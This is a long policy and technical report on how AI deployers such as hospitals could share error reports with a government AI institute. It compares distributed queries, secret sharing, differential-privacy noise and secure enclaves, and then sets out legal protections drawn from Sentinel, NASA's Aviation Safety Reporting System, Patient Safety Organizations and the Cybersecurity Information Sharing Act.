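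The same program works for every partner because each keeps a copy of its data in the same structure, the Sentinel Common Data Model. The model standardises information about patients, diagnoses, procedures and medicines. It uses codes already common in American healthcare, such as ICD-10-CM for diagnoses and the National Drug Code for medicines, so partners have less to translate. FDA's *CDER Conversation* says that reusable query tools remove the need to write a new program for each question.

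The partners do much of the work. *Design considerations, architecture, and use of the Mini-Sentinel distributed data system*, which describes the pilot, says that each partner had to design its own process for extracting its data and converting it to the common model. The partners then ran centrally written programs to check the converted data.

Totals are not enough to answer some questions. Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* allows partners to send information about individuals, such as those who received certain vaccines on certain dates, when a query specifically requires it. Partners must first remove direct identifiers such as names and medical record numbers, although exact dates can still help to identify someone. Only authorised people can see this information. Data collected for one Sentinel purpose can be used for another only if every partner involved gives permission.

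### A question that Sentinel answered

European studies had linked hydrochlorothiazide, a common treatment for high blood pressure, to skin cancer, and the FDA wanted to know whether American patients faced the same risk. The centre asked 17 data partners for data from January 2000 to August 2018, according to Sentinel Initiative's *Non-Melanoma Skin Cancer following Hydrochlorothiazide Use*. It published the programs so outsiders can check the method without seeing any patient's records.

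*Risk of Nonmelanoma Skin Cancer in Association With Use of Hydrochlorothiazide-Containing Products* (Eworuke, Haug and colleagues, 2021) compared people who took hydrochlorothiazide with people who took ACE inhibitors, another treatment for high blood pressure. Patients who receive one drug may differ from those who receive the other, so the researchers matched people from the two groups who, judging by their recorded characteristics, had been about equally likely to receive hydrochlorothiazide. Matching left 5.2 million people in the comparison.

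| Cancer | Cases per 1,000 person-years, hydrochlorothiazide | Cases per 1,000 person-years, ACE inhibitors | Relative risk (hazard ratio) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.06 |
| Basal cell | 2.78 | 2.82 | 0.99 | 0.97 to 1.00 |

For squamous cell cancer, the difference was 0.06 extra cases per 1,000 person-years, or about one for every 16,000 patients treated for a year. The relative risk was higher among white patients, at 1.15. The FDA (2020) announced on 20 August that the drug's label would change to describe the risk and tell patients to protect their skin from the sun. It advised patients to keep taking the drug, because this type of cancer is usually treatable and uncontrolled blood pressure can cause a heart attack or stroke.

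A relative risk of 1.04 is small enough that an unrecorded difference between the groups could explain it. Matching cannot correct for time spent in the sun, for example, if the records do not contain it. However, Eworuke and colleagues also found a higher risk among people who had taken a large total dose, which makes a real effect more likely.

The study also shows why the FDA needed so many partners. If one of them had held a seventeenth of the data and found the same relative risk, its 95% interval would have run from about 0.96 to 1.13, too wide to tell whether the drug had any effect.

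Between 2016 and 2024 the FDA judged Sentinel's main analysis system insufficient for 333 of 579 safety concerns, mostly because insurance claims lack the necessary detail. An exchange for AI could have the same problem, since a query can only use what the partners have recorded.

### Queries in the hospital example

In the invented example, a coordinator could send each hospital a program that counts reviewed drafts, material errors and corrections for each model version. Hospital staff could read the program before running it. The institute would learn that one hospital found 12 errors and another found nine, even if the coordinator removed the hospitals' names. It could then investigate an unusually high rate, or send a second program to count the errors involving blood thinners.

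That second program would work only if every hospital recorded the type of medicine in the same way. The hospitals would also have to agree on what "moderate" and "serious" mean. This is harder than agreeing on a drug code because it depends on the reviewers' judgement, and two clinicians using a common data model can still rate the same error differently.

Queries about the same patients also share one privacy budget, and subtracting one answer from another can reveal information about an individual patient. Each hospital therefore needs to keep a list of the queries it has answered, and its staff need the right to refuse new ones.

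### Secret sharing by hand

Secret sharing hides each hospital's figure as well as its patients' records. We can illustrate this with two of the invented hospitals, doing all the arithmetic modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of any result).

The first hospital found 12 errors. It picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 731, and works out what to add to get a number ending in 012. The answer is 281, because 731 + 281 = 1,012. The second hospital found nine errors and splits that number the same way into 418 and 591, which add up to 1,009. Each hospital sends one share to server A and the other to server B.

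| | Server A receives | Server B receives | Hospital's true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 731 | 281 | 12 |
| Second hospital | 418 | 591 | 9 |
| Total, modulo 1,000 | 149 | 872 | 21 |

Server A adds its shares and gets 1,149, which becomes 149. Server B gets 872. The institute adds these subtotals and gets 1,021, which becomes 21, the correct total. Neither server has seen the 12 or the nine.

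A single share reveals nothing about the hospital's figure. If server A holds 731, the figure could be 12, with a second share of 281, or 400, with a second share of 669. Every figure from 0 to 999 corresponds to exactly one possible second share, so even a faster computer could not work out the figure from one share alone.

In this example, the total must stay below 1,000, because 1,012 errors would look like 12. A real system uses a number much larger than 1,000. The total can also reveal a hospital's figure when few hospitals take part. The first hospital found 12 errors, so if it sees the total of 21, it can work out that the second found nine. With 40 hospitals, 39 would have to pool their figures to work out the remaining one.

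### How servers reject false inputs

Because each share looks random, the servers can't detect when a hospital sends an impossible number. Suppose each of the forty hospitals found 12 errors, for a true total of 480. If one submits 900 instead of 12, the total becomes 1,368, which the servers report as 368, and the institute would have no reason to doubt that figure.

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh introduced in 2017, solves this by having each participant attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its input is within an agreed range without revealing anything else about it. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft technical standard, specifies a current version called Prio3, among other methods.

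A simplified version for the invented hospitals uses binary digits. Nine of these can represent any number from 0 to 511. The hospital splits each digit into shares and proves that every digit d satisfies

d × (d − 1) = 0

The hospital writes its count as nine binary digits and proves that each digit equals its own square, which in ordinary arithmetic is true only of 0 and 1. Each server checks the proof with its own shares of the digits, and the servers compare results that reveal nothing about the digits. To show that its count is no higher than 400, the hospital can prove in the same way that the count plus 111 also fits into nine binary digits, which can hold at most 511. The servers discard any report that fails these checks.

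Real systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime number instead of 1,000, so that only 0 and 1 satisfy the equation. Modulo 1,000, 376 would also satisfy it, because 376 × 375 is 141,000, which leaves no remainder when divided by 1,000.

A number can pass the range proof and still be false. For example, a hospital that found 12 errors could report five. The method keeps absurd numbers out of the total, but the institute needs other evidence to detect plausible lies.

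### The Distributed Aggregation Protocol

To use Prio3 over the internet, the hospitals and servers need rules for exchanging messages. Engineers from Divvi Up, Cloudflare Research and Mozilla began writing them in February 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*. The protocol, usually called DAP, is now a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) published draft 20, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, on 21 October. DAP is still a work in progress, so an institute that adopted it now might have to change its software later.

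DAP requires exactly two servers, a leader and a helper. In the invented example, each hospital would encrypt one share for each server and send both to the leader. The leader would pass on the helper's share without being able to read it. The two servers would check the proof together, then each would add up its own shares and send the institute an encrypted subtotal. Only the institute could decrypt and combine the subtotals.

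Several rules help to prevent differencing attacks. The servers count each report only once, refuse to release a total from too few reports, and reject reports that arrive after they have released the total for that period. Because of the last rule, a hospital that finds a mistake in its October figures after the institute has collected the total cannot simply send a correction.

A minimum number of reports does not by itself guarantee a minimum number of hospitals. If each invented hospital sent a separate report for every draft it reviewed, a set of 400 reports could all come from one hospital and reveal its 12 errors. The hospitals can avoid this by each sending one report per quarter. They should send it even when they have found no errors, because a server can identify the senders, and a hospital that reported only when it found errors would reveal that it had some.

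Someone could also distort the total by pretending to be several hospitals. DAP does not require participants to prove their identity, because this would be impractical for something like an app without user accounts. Forty known hospitals can easily prove theirs, and the exchange should require them to.

### If the servers collude

If the two servers pool their shares, they can recover every hospital's figure. They only need to add 731 and 281 to get the first hospital's 12. No proof or encryption in DAP prevents this, and it could happen by accident. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both servers stored unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company could reassemble the data.

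The method protects privacy as long as one server's operator follows the rules, even if the other operator is dishonest and works with the institute. Accuracy depends on both operators, because either can change the total by sending a false subtotal. The operators should therefore have different owners, staff and cloud suppliers, and neither should have a reason to want a particular result. An association of hospitals could run one server and a national statistics office the other, but the model's developer should not run either.

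This privacy means the institute sees less detail. A total of 480 errors could mean that 40 hospitals found 12 each, or that 39 found seven each and one found 207, which would suggest a serious problem with that hospital's set-up. To tell these cases apart, the institute could ask each hospital to mark which band its error rate falls into, such as below 2%, 2% to 5% or above 5%. Prio3 can add up the answers, so the institute would learn how many hospitals are in each band but not which ones. The institute has to plan this question in advance, because DAP does not allow it to reuse old reports for a new one.

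### Adding noise once instead of forty times

Secret sharing hides where a number came from but leaves the total exact, so the figures still need noise for differential privacy. The usefulness of the total depends heavily on who adds the noise.

Suppose each hospital adds its own noise at an epsilon of 0.5 before sending its count. As before, the noise has a scale of 2, so its variance is 2 × 2² = 8. Some of the noise cancels out when the counts are added, but the variances from the 40 hospitals add up to 320. The total therefore has a standard deviation of √320, or about 18, and a 95% range of about 35 in either direction. If the servers could instead add noise once, to the securely computed total, the range would be about 6, as it was for a single hospital.

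The obvious way to add noise in DAP is for each server to add the full amount to its own subtotal. One dishonest server then can't remove the protection, because it doesn't know what noise the other added. With both servers' noise, the range is about 8.

| Who adds noise | Total of 480 material errors | Total of 80 serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 40 hospitals | 480 ± 35 | 80 ± 35 |
| Each of the two servers | 480 ± 8 | 80 ± 8 |
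| One source, after the secure calculation | 480 ± 6 | 80 ± 6 |

Whether noise is added once or by every hospital matters much less for common errors than for rare ones. Even without noise, the random choice of 16,000 drafts makes the count of 480 uncertain by about 42, and noise from every hospital raises this only to about 55. But if an update to the model raised the number of serious errors, which are rarer, from 80 to 120, the institute would probably notice if noise had been added once, and probably would not if every hospital had added its own.

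Noise added by each hospital makes the total less precise, but it protects patients even if both server operators are dishonest. A programme that can't find two operators everyone trusts may have to accept the lower precision.

### Secure enclaves

Some questions require more computation than is practical with secret sharing. If the institute wanted a language model to read all 16,000 drafts and sort the errors by type, it would be more practical to use an enclave, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the computer's owner cannot read it. Each hospital in the example would first check the attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code the enclave is running. It would then send its encrypted drafts, and the enclave would release only the results. An institute can also use enclaves to prove what its own tests found.

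Attestation shows which code is running but not whether it is safe. A program that every hospital has approved could still print a patient's name in its results. Someone has to review the code, and the output needs the same protection as any other published figure.

OpenMined, the non-profit that also has a research agreement with the American institute, builds software for this kind of work. Beers and Toner (2025), of the Georgetown research centre CSET, describe two of OpenMined's trials in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

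One trial was for the Christchurch Call, a group of more than 120 governments, companies and civil society organisations formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, to tackle extremist content online. In 2023 outside researchers studied whether the video site Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. This trial used a secure server instead of an enclave. Dailymotion uploaded data linking each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The researchers never saw this data. They wrote their code using mock data and sent it with an explanation to Dailymotion, which approved it and let it run. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

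This is close to a query under Sentinel, and it used a real company's data without the long legal review that usually delays such research. But Dailymotion supplied the data and could have refused the question. An institute that used the same method would get answers only to questions that deployers allowed, unless a law gave it stronger rights.

The other trial, between the UK institute and Anthropic, did use an enclave. It tested whether the institute could evaluate a model without seeing its weights or showing Anthropic the test questions. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and both sides had to approve it. The enclave then produced certificates showing that it had run only that code.

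The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and questions from CAMEL Biology, a public dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect. Once the model and data were in place, the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial showed that a government body and a company could agree on the procedure and carry it out. It did not show that the procedure could handle a modern model, which is far larger, or withstand a determined attempt to steal the model or data.

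Beers and Toner accept that the largest models would need significant engineering, but say that the foundational research problems have been solved. They conclude that companies "can no longer use privacy, security, and IP as conclusive excuses" for refusing access. I think this goes too far, because a trial with public assets is weak evidence about security, and researchers have since found serious faults in the hardware that enclaves depend on.

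### Weaknesses in enclave hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and British universities published an attack called Battering RAM. It uses a circuit board that costs about $50 and sits between the processor and its memory. The board behaves normally while the computer starts and passes its checks, then redirects the processor to memory that the attacker controls. The attack defeated the protections in Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two of the main enclave technologies, on machines with the older DDR4 memory.

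Soon afterwards, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that works on newer DDR5 memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. The team extracted keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer look like a secure enclave. In the invented example, hospitals could check the signature, find it valid and send their patients' drafts to the attacker.

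Both attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such attacks. That limit is reasonable for a company that mainly fears hackers on the internet, but less so for an exchange that uses an enclave because it does not trust the computer's operator, whose staff can open the case.

StackWarp, an attack that researchers at the German centre CISPA disclosed in January 2026, uses a flaw in AMD processors. It lets someone who controls the host computer's software interfere with a program inside a protected virtual machine, without physical access to the computer. AMD has released patches, and hospitals should check that the attestation confirms the operator has installed them.

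Enclaves are still useful, because an attacker needs access and considerable skill. But a successful attack could expose every record in the enclave, while a dishonest operator of one server in a secret-sharing system learns nothing alone. Hospitals should therefore send an enclave only the text needed for the question and have it deleted afterwards. The machine should be in a building with strict physical security, run by an operator with nothing to gain from the data. For simple totals, the exchange could also run its two secret-sharing servers inside enclaves from different manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to break both.

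### Choosing an arrangement

The choice depends mainly on the number of deployers and how settled the questions are. A pilot with five hospitals will change its questions often, and mainly needs to find out whether the hospitals can all fill in the same fields. Secret sharing would be of little use at that stage, since four hospitals could work out the fifth's figure by pooling theirs and subtracting them from the total. Once the fields are stable and more hospitals have joined, it is worth paying for two servers to protect the most sensitive counts.

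A national system has to cover deployers that could never maintain a common data model. A small clinic could not run Sentinel-style programs, but it might manage to enter a few counts into a form that splits them automatically. Larger deployers could answer detailed queries for their sector, and the institute could reserve enclaves for the few questions that require reading text.

| | Small pilot | Sector programme | National system |
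|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5 hospitals | 40 hospitals | Thousands of hospitals, banks and government departments |
| Main arrangement | The same simple query, which staff at each hospital read and run | Queries through a coordinator, with a common data model | Secret sharing for a few core counts |
| Addition | None | Secret sharing for sensitive counts, such as serious errors | Queries to large deployers; enclaves for a few questions about text |
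| Who adds noise | Each hospital | Each hospital for queries; both servers for secret sharing | Both servers for core counts; each deployer for queries |
| What the institute sees | Each hospital's noisy answer | Answers without hospitals' names, and totals | Mostly totals |
| Main weakness | Too few reviews to detect modest changes | The work of converting data | Little detail about the cause of a problem |
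| Ready to expand when | All the hospitals can fill in the same fields | Two independent operators have run the servers for a year | Not applicable |

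## Legal protections and limits on what the government may do with the records

Noise, secret sharing and enclaves limit what an institute receives, but not what it does with information it lawfully holds. Some of that information, such as a case report of a serious error, could identify people. An official with permission to read such a report could leak it or pass it to the police. A journalist could request it under a freedom-of-information law, and a lawyer could ask a court to order its release.

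Governments do reuse records in this way. From 2017, NHS Digital, which held national patient data in England, gave the Home Office patients' last known addresses to help it trace people for immigration enforcement. Better encryption would not have prevented this, because NHS Digital shared the addresses under a written agreement. Ministers restricted the practice in May 2018 after doctors and MPs objected.

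### When disclosure breaks people's expectations

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps to explain the objections. On this theory, a transfer of information violates privacy when it departs from the norms of the setting in which people shared the information, even if the information was never secret. Each transfer has a sender, a recipient, a person concerned, a type of information, and a condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality or consent. If any of these changes, the transfer needs a new justification. The addresses that patients gave their doctors went to a new recipient for a new purpose.

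*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI companies that report users to law enforcement without being asked. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. OpenAI, by contrast, did not tell the police in June 2025 when it suspended an account used for conversations about gun violence. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

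Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria for such referrals, drawn largely from American rules on when therapists, healthcare providers and email companies may break confidentiality. A referral must involve a serious risk to life or physical safety and rest on facts in the conversation. A human must make the decision, the company must hand over no more than necessary, and users must be able to read the rules in advance. The danger should normally be imminent and have an identifiable target. Finally, they recommend keeping self-harm cases away from the police, telling the user once the danger has passed, and requiring separate legal approval before the state punishes someone for the conversation itself.

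Three of the researchers checked 27 public documents from six American companies against these criteria, and all three agreed on 41 of 48 judgements. No company said which facts would lead it to make a referral or promised to tell the user afterwards. Only OpenAI's safety notice limited referrals to imminent risks to other people, but the company's privacy policy allowed it to share information with governments for other reasons, including to protect property. Someone who read only the notice would expect more privacy than the policy provides.

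The study covers published policies, not actual referrals. It is based on the principle that a company should use a conversation only to respond to the user, which is a moral choice and does not come from a survey of users. The criteria suit police referrals better than an exchange meant for learning. Few of the invented hospitals' case reports would describe an imminent danger, since the error has already happened. However, the requirements for advance notice, minimal information and separate control over later use apply equally well to the hospitals.

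Patients probably wouldn't be surprised that a hospital counts errors and shares the total, but they might be surprised to learn that a government AI institute holds an account of their overdose. They would have good reason to object if that account reached an immigration officer, and some might then tell their doctors less. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that views of sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed government surveillance, although this is only indirect evidence about patients.

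### The safeguards and what each prevents

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Possible rule for the invented hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and stated purpose | The institute collects data in case it is useful one day | Use reports only to measure, reproduce and correct errors in AI drafts |
| Bar on reuse | Police or immigration officers use a report against a patient or clinician | No use against anyone identifiable in a report without a court order |
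| Retention limit | An old report leaks, or a later government finds a new use for it | Delete case reports a year after the investigation ends |
| Access log | An official looks up a neighbour | Record who opened each report and why; someone outside the team checks the log |
| Freedom-of-information exemption | A competitor obtains a report by asking for it | Exempt case reports but publish national totals |
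| Independent oversight | The institute breaks its rules and nobody outside notices | Outside auditors inspect the files and publish their findings |
| Notice | People cannot object because they have never heard of the exchange | Explain it in the privacy notice; tell patients if an identifiable report about them leaves the hospital |

The bar on reuse is the hardest limit to write, because governments usually want an exception for crime. Under the US Right to Financial Privacy Act, a federal agency that holds a bank customer's records generally cannot transfer them to another agency without telling the customer, according to the bank regulator OCC (2001). But according to OpenJurist's *12 USC 3412*, the restrictions do not apply if an agency that obtained the records while supervising a bank sends them to the attorney general and a supervisory official certifies that they may be relevant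 to a federal crime. This safeguard is weak because it depends on one official's certification.

American law is stricter about records of drug and alcohol treatment. Nobody may use them against the patient in criminal or other proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. Cheon and colleagues model their proposal on this rule, and the rule would also suit the hospitals' exchange.

Parliament or Congress should put the main safeguards in a statute, because the institute could change a policy it wrote itself. The statute should include penalties. For example, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires guidelines that set specific limits on how long agencies may keep shared information and include sanctions for officials who break the rules, according to the copy on OMB.report.

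### Data protection law in the EU and Britain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart apply to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Both exclude properly anonymised totals, but they usually cover a case report that replaces the patient's name with a code, since the hospital can still connect the code to the patient. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. The sender must still tell people who will receive their data, and the ruling does not bind British courts. An institute that received details of an unusual overdose would be unwise to rely on the ruling, because those details could identify the patient.

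The hospital and the institute each need a lawful basis under Article 6. If the law required the hospital to report, that obligation would be its basis. In a voluntary scheme, a private hospital or bank could rely on its "legitimate interests" if they outweighed the individual's. A public body cannot use this basis for its official work and would normally rely on a public task set out in law. British law accepts a government department's functions as such a task, which probably covers the AI Security Institute because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But those functions are so broad that they barely limit what the institute could use the records for.

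Using health data also requires an exception under Article 9, which otherwise prohibits it. One exception covers public health, including high standards of quality and safety in healthcare, but it needs a basis in law. Consent is a poor alternative because patients can refuse or withdraw it, and if those who refuse differ from the rest, the reviewed drafts no longer represent all patients.

English common law also imposes a duty of confidence. To share a patient's records for purposes beyond that patient's own care, a hospital usually needs consent, a strong public-interest reason, or approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006.

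Once a transfer is lawful, the GDPR requires many of the safeguards in the table. The institute must state a purpose, collect only the data it needs, keep it secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation responsible must assess that risk beforehand. The institute must also tell people that it holds their data, unless contacting them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

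Data protection law does not fully prevent the police or immigration officers from reusing the records. British law exempts crime prevention and immigration control from some data protection duties, and the GDPR allows EU countries to legislate for similar exemptions. The exchange therefore needs its own rule against such reuse.

Sending data abroad is harder. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework lets European organisations send personal data to American companies that sign up to it, but it does not cover agencies such as NIST. A European hospital would need another legal instrument to send an identifiable report to the American institute, and sharing anonymous totals would be simpler.

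### Freedom-of-information requests

Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to the AI Security Institute through its parent department. The department can withhold information if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which whoever supplied it could sue, but an official's promise of confidentiality does not by itself settle the matter. Personal data has a separate exemption. If release would harm someone's commercial interests, the department must also decide whether the public interest favours release, and a hospital can't be certain in advance what it will decide.

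A statute can give more certainty. American law exempts information shared under the 2015 Act from federal disclosure rules and, according to the text on GovInfo, from state, tribal and local freedom-of-information laws. eCFR's *FOIA exemptions and restrictions on use of PCII* sets out a similar but older protection for information about critical infrastructure, which also limits the purposes for which regulators and other agencies may use what they receive. A statute could exempt the hospitals' exchange's case reports in the same way. There is less reason to exempt the national error rate, because patients and taxpayers have an interest in knowing it.

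### Contracts with clients and vendors

A hospital's contract with the supplier of its drafting software may treat prompts, settings and technical problems as the supplier's confidential information. Confidentiality clauses normally allow disclosures that the law requires, but that exception does not cover records the hospital volunteers. Some software licences also forbid customers from publishing test results. Database companies have used these terms, known as DeWitt clauses, since the 1980s, and an AI supplier could argue that an error rate counts as a test result.

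Banks also owe their customers a duty of confidentiality. In England this duty comes from a 1924 case, *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank*, which allows disclosure when the law compels it, when a duty to the public or the bank's own interests require it, or when the customer agrees. A bank should not rely on the vague public-duty exception to share an identifiable loan file. Sharing counts of errors across thousands of files carries much less risk.

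Deployers can avoid most disputes by agreeing on a contract clause with the supplier before they buy a system. The clause could let the deployer give the agreed performance record and reports of serious errors to a named institute or an intermediary acting for it. The supplier could ask the deployer to remove prices and source code, and could receive a copy, but could not veto the report or end the contract because of it. If the institute published a standard clause, small clinics would not have to negotiate their own.

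### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Few pilots wanted to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no authority over pilots, became the recipient. The Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others:

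1. The reporter describes the event and writes their name and telephone number on a separate identification strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone for details.
3. NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no record of the name.
4. The analysts remove other identifying details. The public database gives only the month of the event and a six-hour period.

The stamped strip proves that the reporter filed on time. The FAA will not fine reporters or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if they reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had found no other violation in the previous five years. It can still put the violation on record. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes on reports of these with the reporter's name attached.

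NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year recently. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It sends alerts about hazards to the FAA, airports and manufacturers, and publishes lessons for pilots. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

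The reports NASA receives are voluntary and unverified, so they can't show how common a problem is. Nobody can question a reporter after NASA has returned the strip. The immunity is also hard to copy, because it depends on a single agency that issues pilots' licences and can promise not to punish them. A clinician who missed an error in a draft might face an employer, a professional regulator and a patient's lawyer, and an AI institute cannot make that promise on behalf of any of them.

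### Patient Safety Organizations

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the information instead of the person. A hospital can collect reports of errors in a designated internal system and send them to a Patient Safety Organization, an outside body listed by the federal health department, which compares reports from many hospitals and sends back advice. The Act calls this material "patient safety work product" and makes it privileged, so courts generally cannot order its release or use it as evidence. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a judge may allow its use in a criminal case after reviewing it in private and finding that it contains material evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.

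The privilege does not cover patients' medical records, bills or other original documents. An injured patient can still obtain the discharge summary and ask the clinician about it under oath.

In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and that 97% of those hospitals found it valuable. The second figure is encouraging, but it measures satisfaction rather than harm prevented. By then the Act had been in force for more than a decade, yet the national database meant to combine the results published its first figures only that year.

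Courts have also disagreed with hospitals about what the Act protects. Kentucky's supreme court ruled in 2014 that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold an incident report that state law required it to create. Florida's supreme court ruled similarly in 2017, relying partly on patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse medical incidents. The federal health department advised in 2016 that a record made to meet another legal duty does not qualify for protection. A hospital may therefore need one record for the regulator and another for learning from incidents, and it can lose the protection if it confuses them.

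If the invented hospitals were American, they could review their AI drafts within this system. Their Patient Safety Organization could then send the institute findings that identified no patient, clinician or hospital. But findings released in this form lose their privilege, so the Act would protect the hospitals' internal reviews better than it would protect anything the institute received.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

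The 2015 Act protects companies that share indicators with the government or each other. Indicators are technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a malicious website. According to Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the main protections are that companies that follow the rules are not liable for sharing, competition law does not prevent them from sharing, and the shared information is exempt from disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

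Sharing is voluntary. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the Act does not let agencies demand information, withhold indicators from a company that shares none, or make sharing a condition of a federal contract. The Act also restricts regulators' use of shared indicators against companies, but it permits some other uses, including prosecuting certain serious crimes.

Much of the sharing happens through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives its record:

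| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participating organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Much of the fall after 2020 came from one participant. The Record reported that a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them because of unspecified security concerns about transferring data to the service. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity company that supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the total would have been less than 2.3 million. An institute that looked only at the total would think the service had recovered, although the service had about a third as many participants as in 2020.

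The legal protections were in force throughout the decline, so they were not enough to keep participants. DHS OIG attributes part of the problem to inadequate outreach by CISA. The participants it interviewed found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations it approached gave feedback, and those 10 may have been the most enthusiastic. In an earlier review, DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information.

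The privacy record looks better. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found no known harm to Americans' privacy or civil liberties from sharing in 2023 and 2024, and no notices that anyone had failed to remove unrelated personal information. The inspectors must report to Congress every two years, and an AI exchange needs the same kind of oversight. But protecting privacy would be much harder with hospital case reports than with the address of a malicious website, which seldom reveals anything about a patient.

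The Act is only temporarily in force. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again on 30 January 2026. Four days later President Trump signed a renewal until 30 September 2026, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). Congress backdated the renewal to cover the gaps.

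Congress has since extended the Act to 11 December 2026. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). On 3 December senators were still negotiating a package that might include the defence bill, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). A company deciding whether to share a report in December could not know whether the law would protect similar reports in January.

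Even if Congress renews the Act, it will be of limited use to the invented hospitals. It does not mention AI, although the House bill would add a definition of AI. Hidden instructions in a referral letter might count as a sign of a cyberattack, but a draft that omits a blood thinner would not.

### The dispute over legal shields

A candid report sets out what failed, when the organisation found out and what its staff knew at the time. Hoefer points out that these details help prevent the next incident but are just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. A hospital's lawyers might therefore advise it to write as little as possible. GovAI's proposal to pilot legal protection for early reports is meant to change that advice.

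The history of aviation reporting supports the case for legal protection, since pilots were much more willing to report once NASA received the reports. But the change of recipient may have mattered as much as the immunity. The lapses in the 2015 Act could help show how much protection matters by itself, because companies temporarily lost it while the sharing service remained available. The inspectors' figures don't cover the lapses, because they stop at the end of 2024.

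Legal shields can hide facts from the people who were harmed. A patient who never learns that an AI system caused an error cannot seek compensation, and a hospital might keep using a system it knows is unsafe. Stein and colleagues note that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety when governments promised full confidentiality for the monitoring of products on the market.

A common compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. For example, under a 2022 American law on mandatory cyber incident reports, courts cannot admit as evidence or order the release of a report or any document created solely to prepare it. Other documents about the incident remain available. The government must also protect personal information in the reports, according to the text on FindLaw.

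Suppose that one of the invented hospitals discharges a patient with a summary that omits her blood thinner, and she has a stroke. The hospital sends the institute a case report. If she sues, the compromise would divide the evidence like this:

| Open to the patient's lawyers | Protected |
|---|---|
| Her medical notes, the AI draft and the signed summary | The case report |
| System logs that show the model's version and the clinician's edits | Drafts of the report and letters to the institute about it |
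| The clinician's testimony about what happened | The reviewer's opinion, written for the report, on why it happened |

This works well for her own case, because she can prove the omission without the report. Her lawyers would have to pay an expert to explain the cause, but that is normal in medical cases.

The compromise does not help a patient who does not know that the error occurred, so hospitals should also be required to tell patients about errors. England already requires this for incidents that cause significant harm, under the duty of candour. A hospital that deletes its logs after 90 days could also leave the protected report as the only account of what happened. Protection should therefore depend on the hospital keeping the original draft, logs and settings for as long as a patient can sue.

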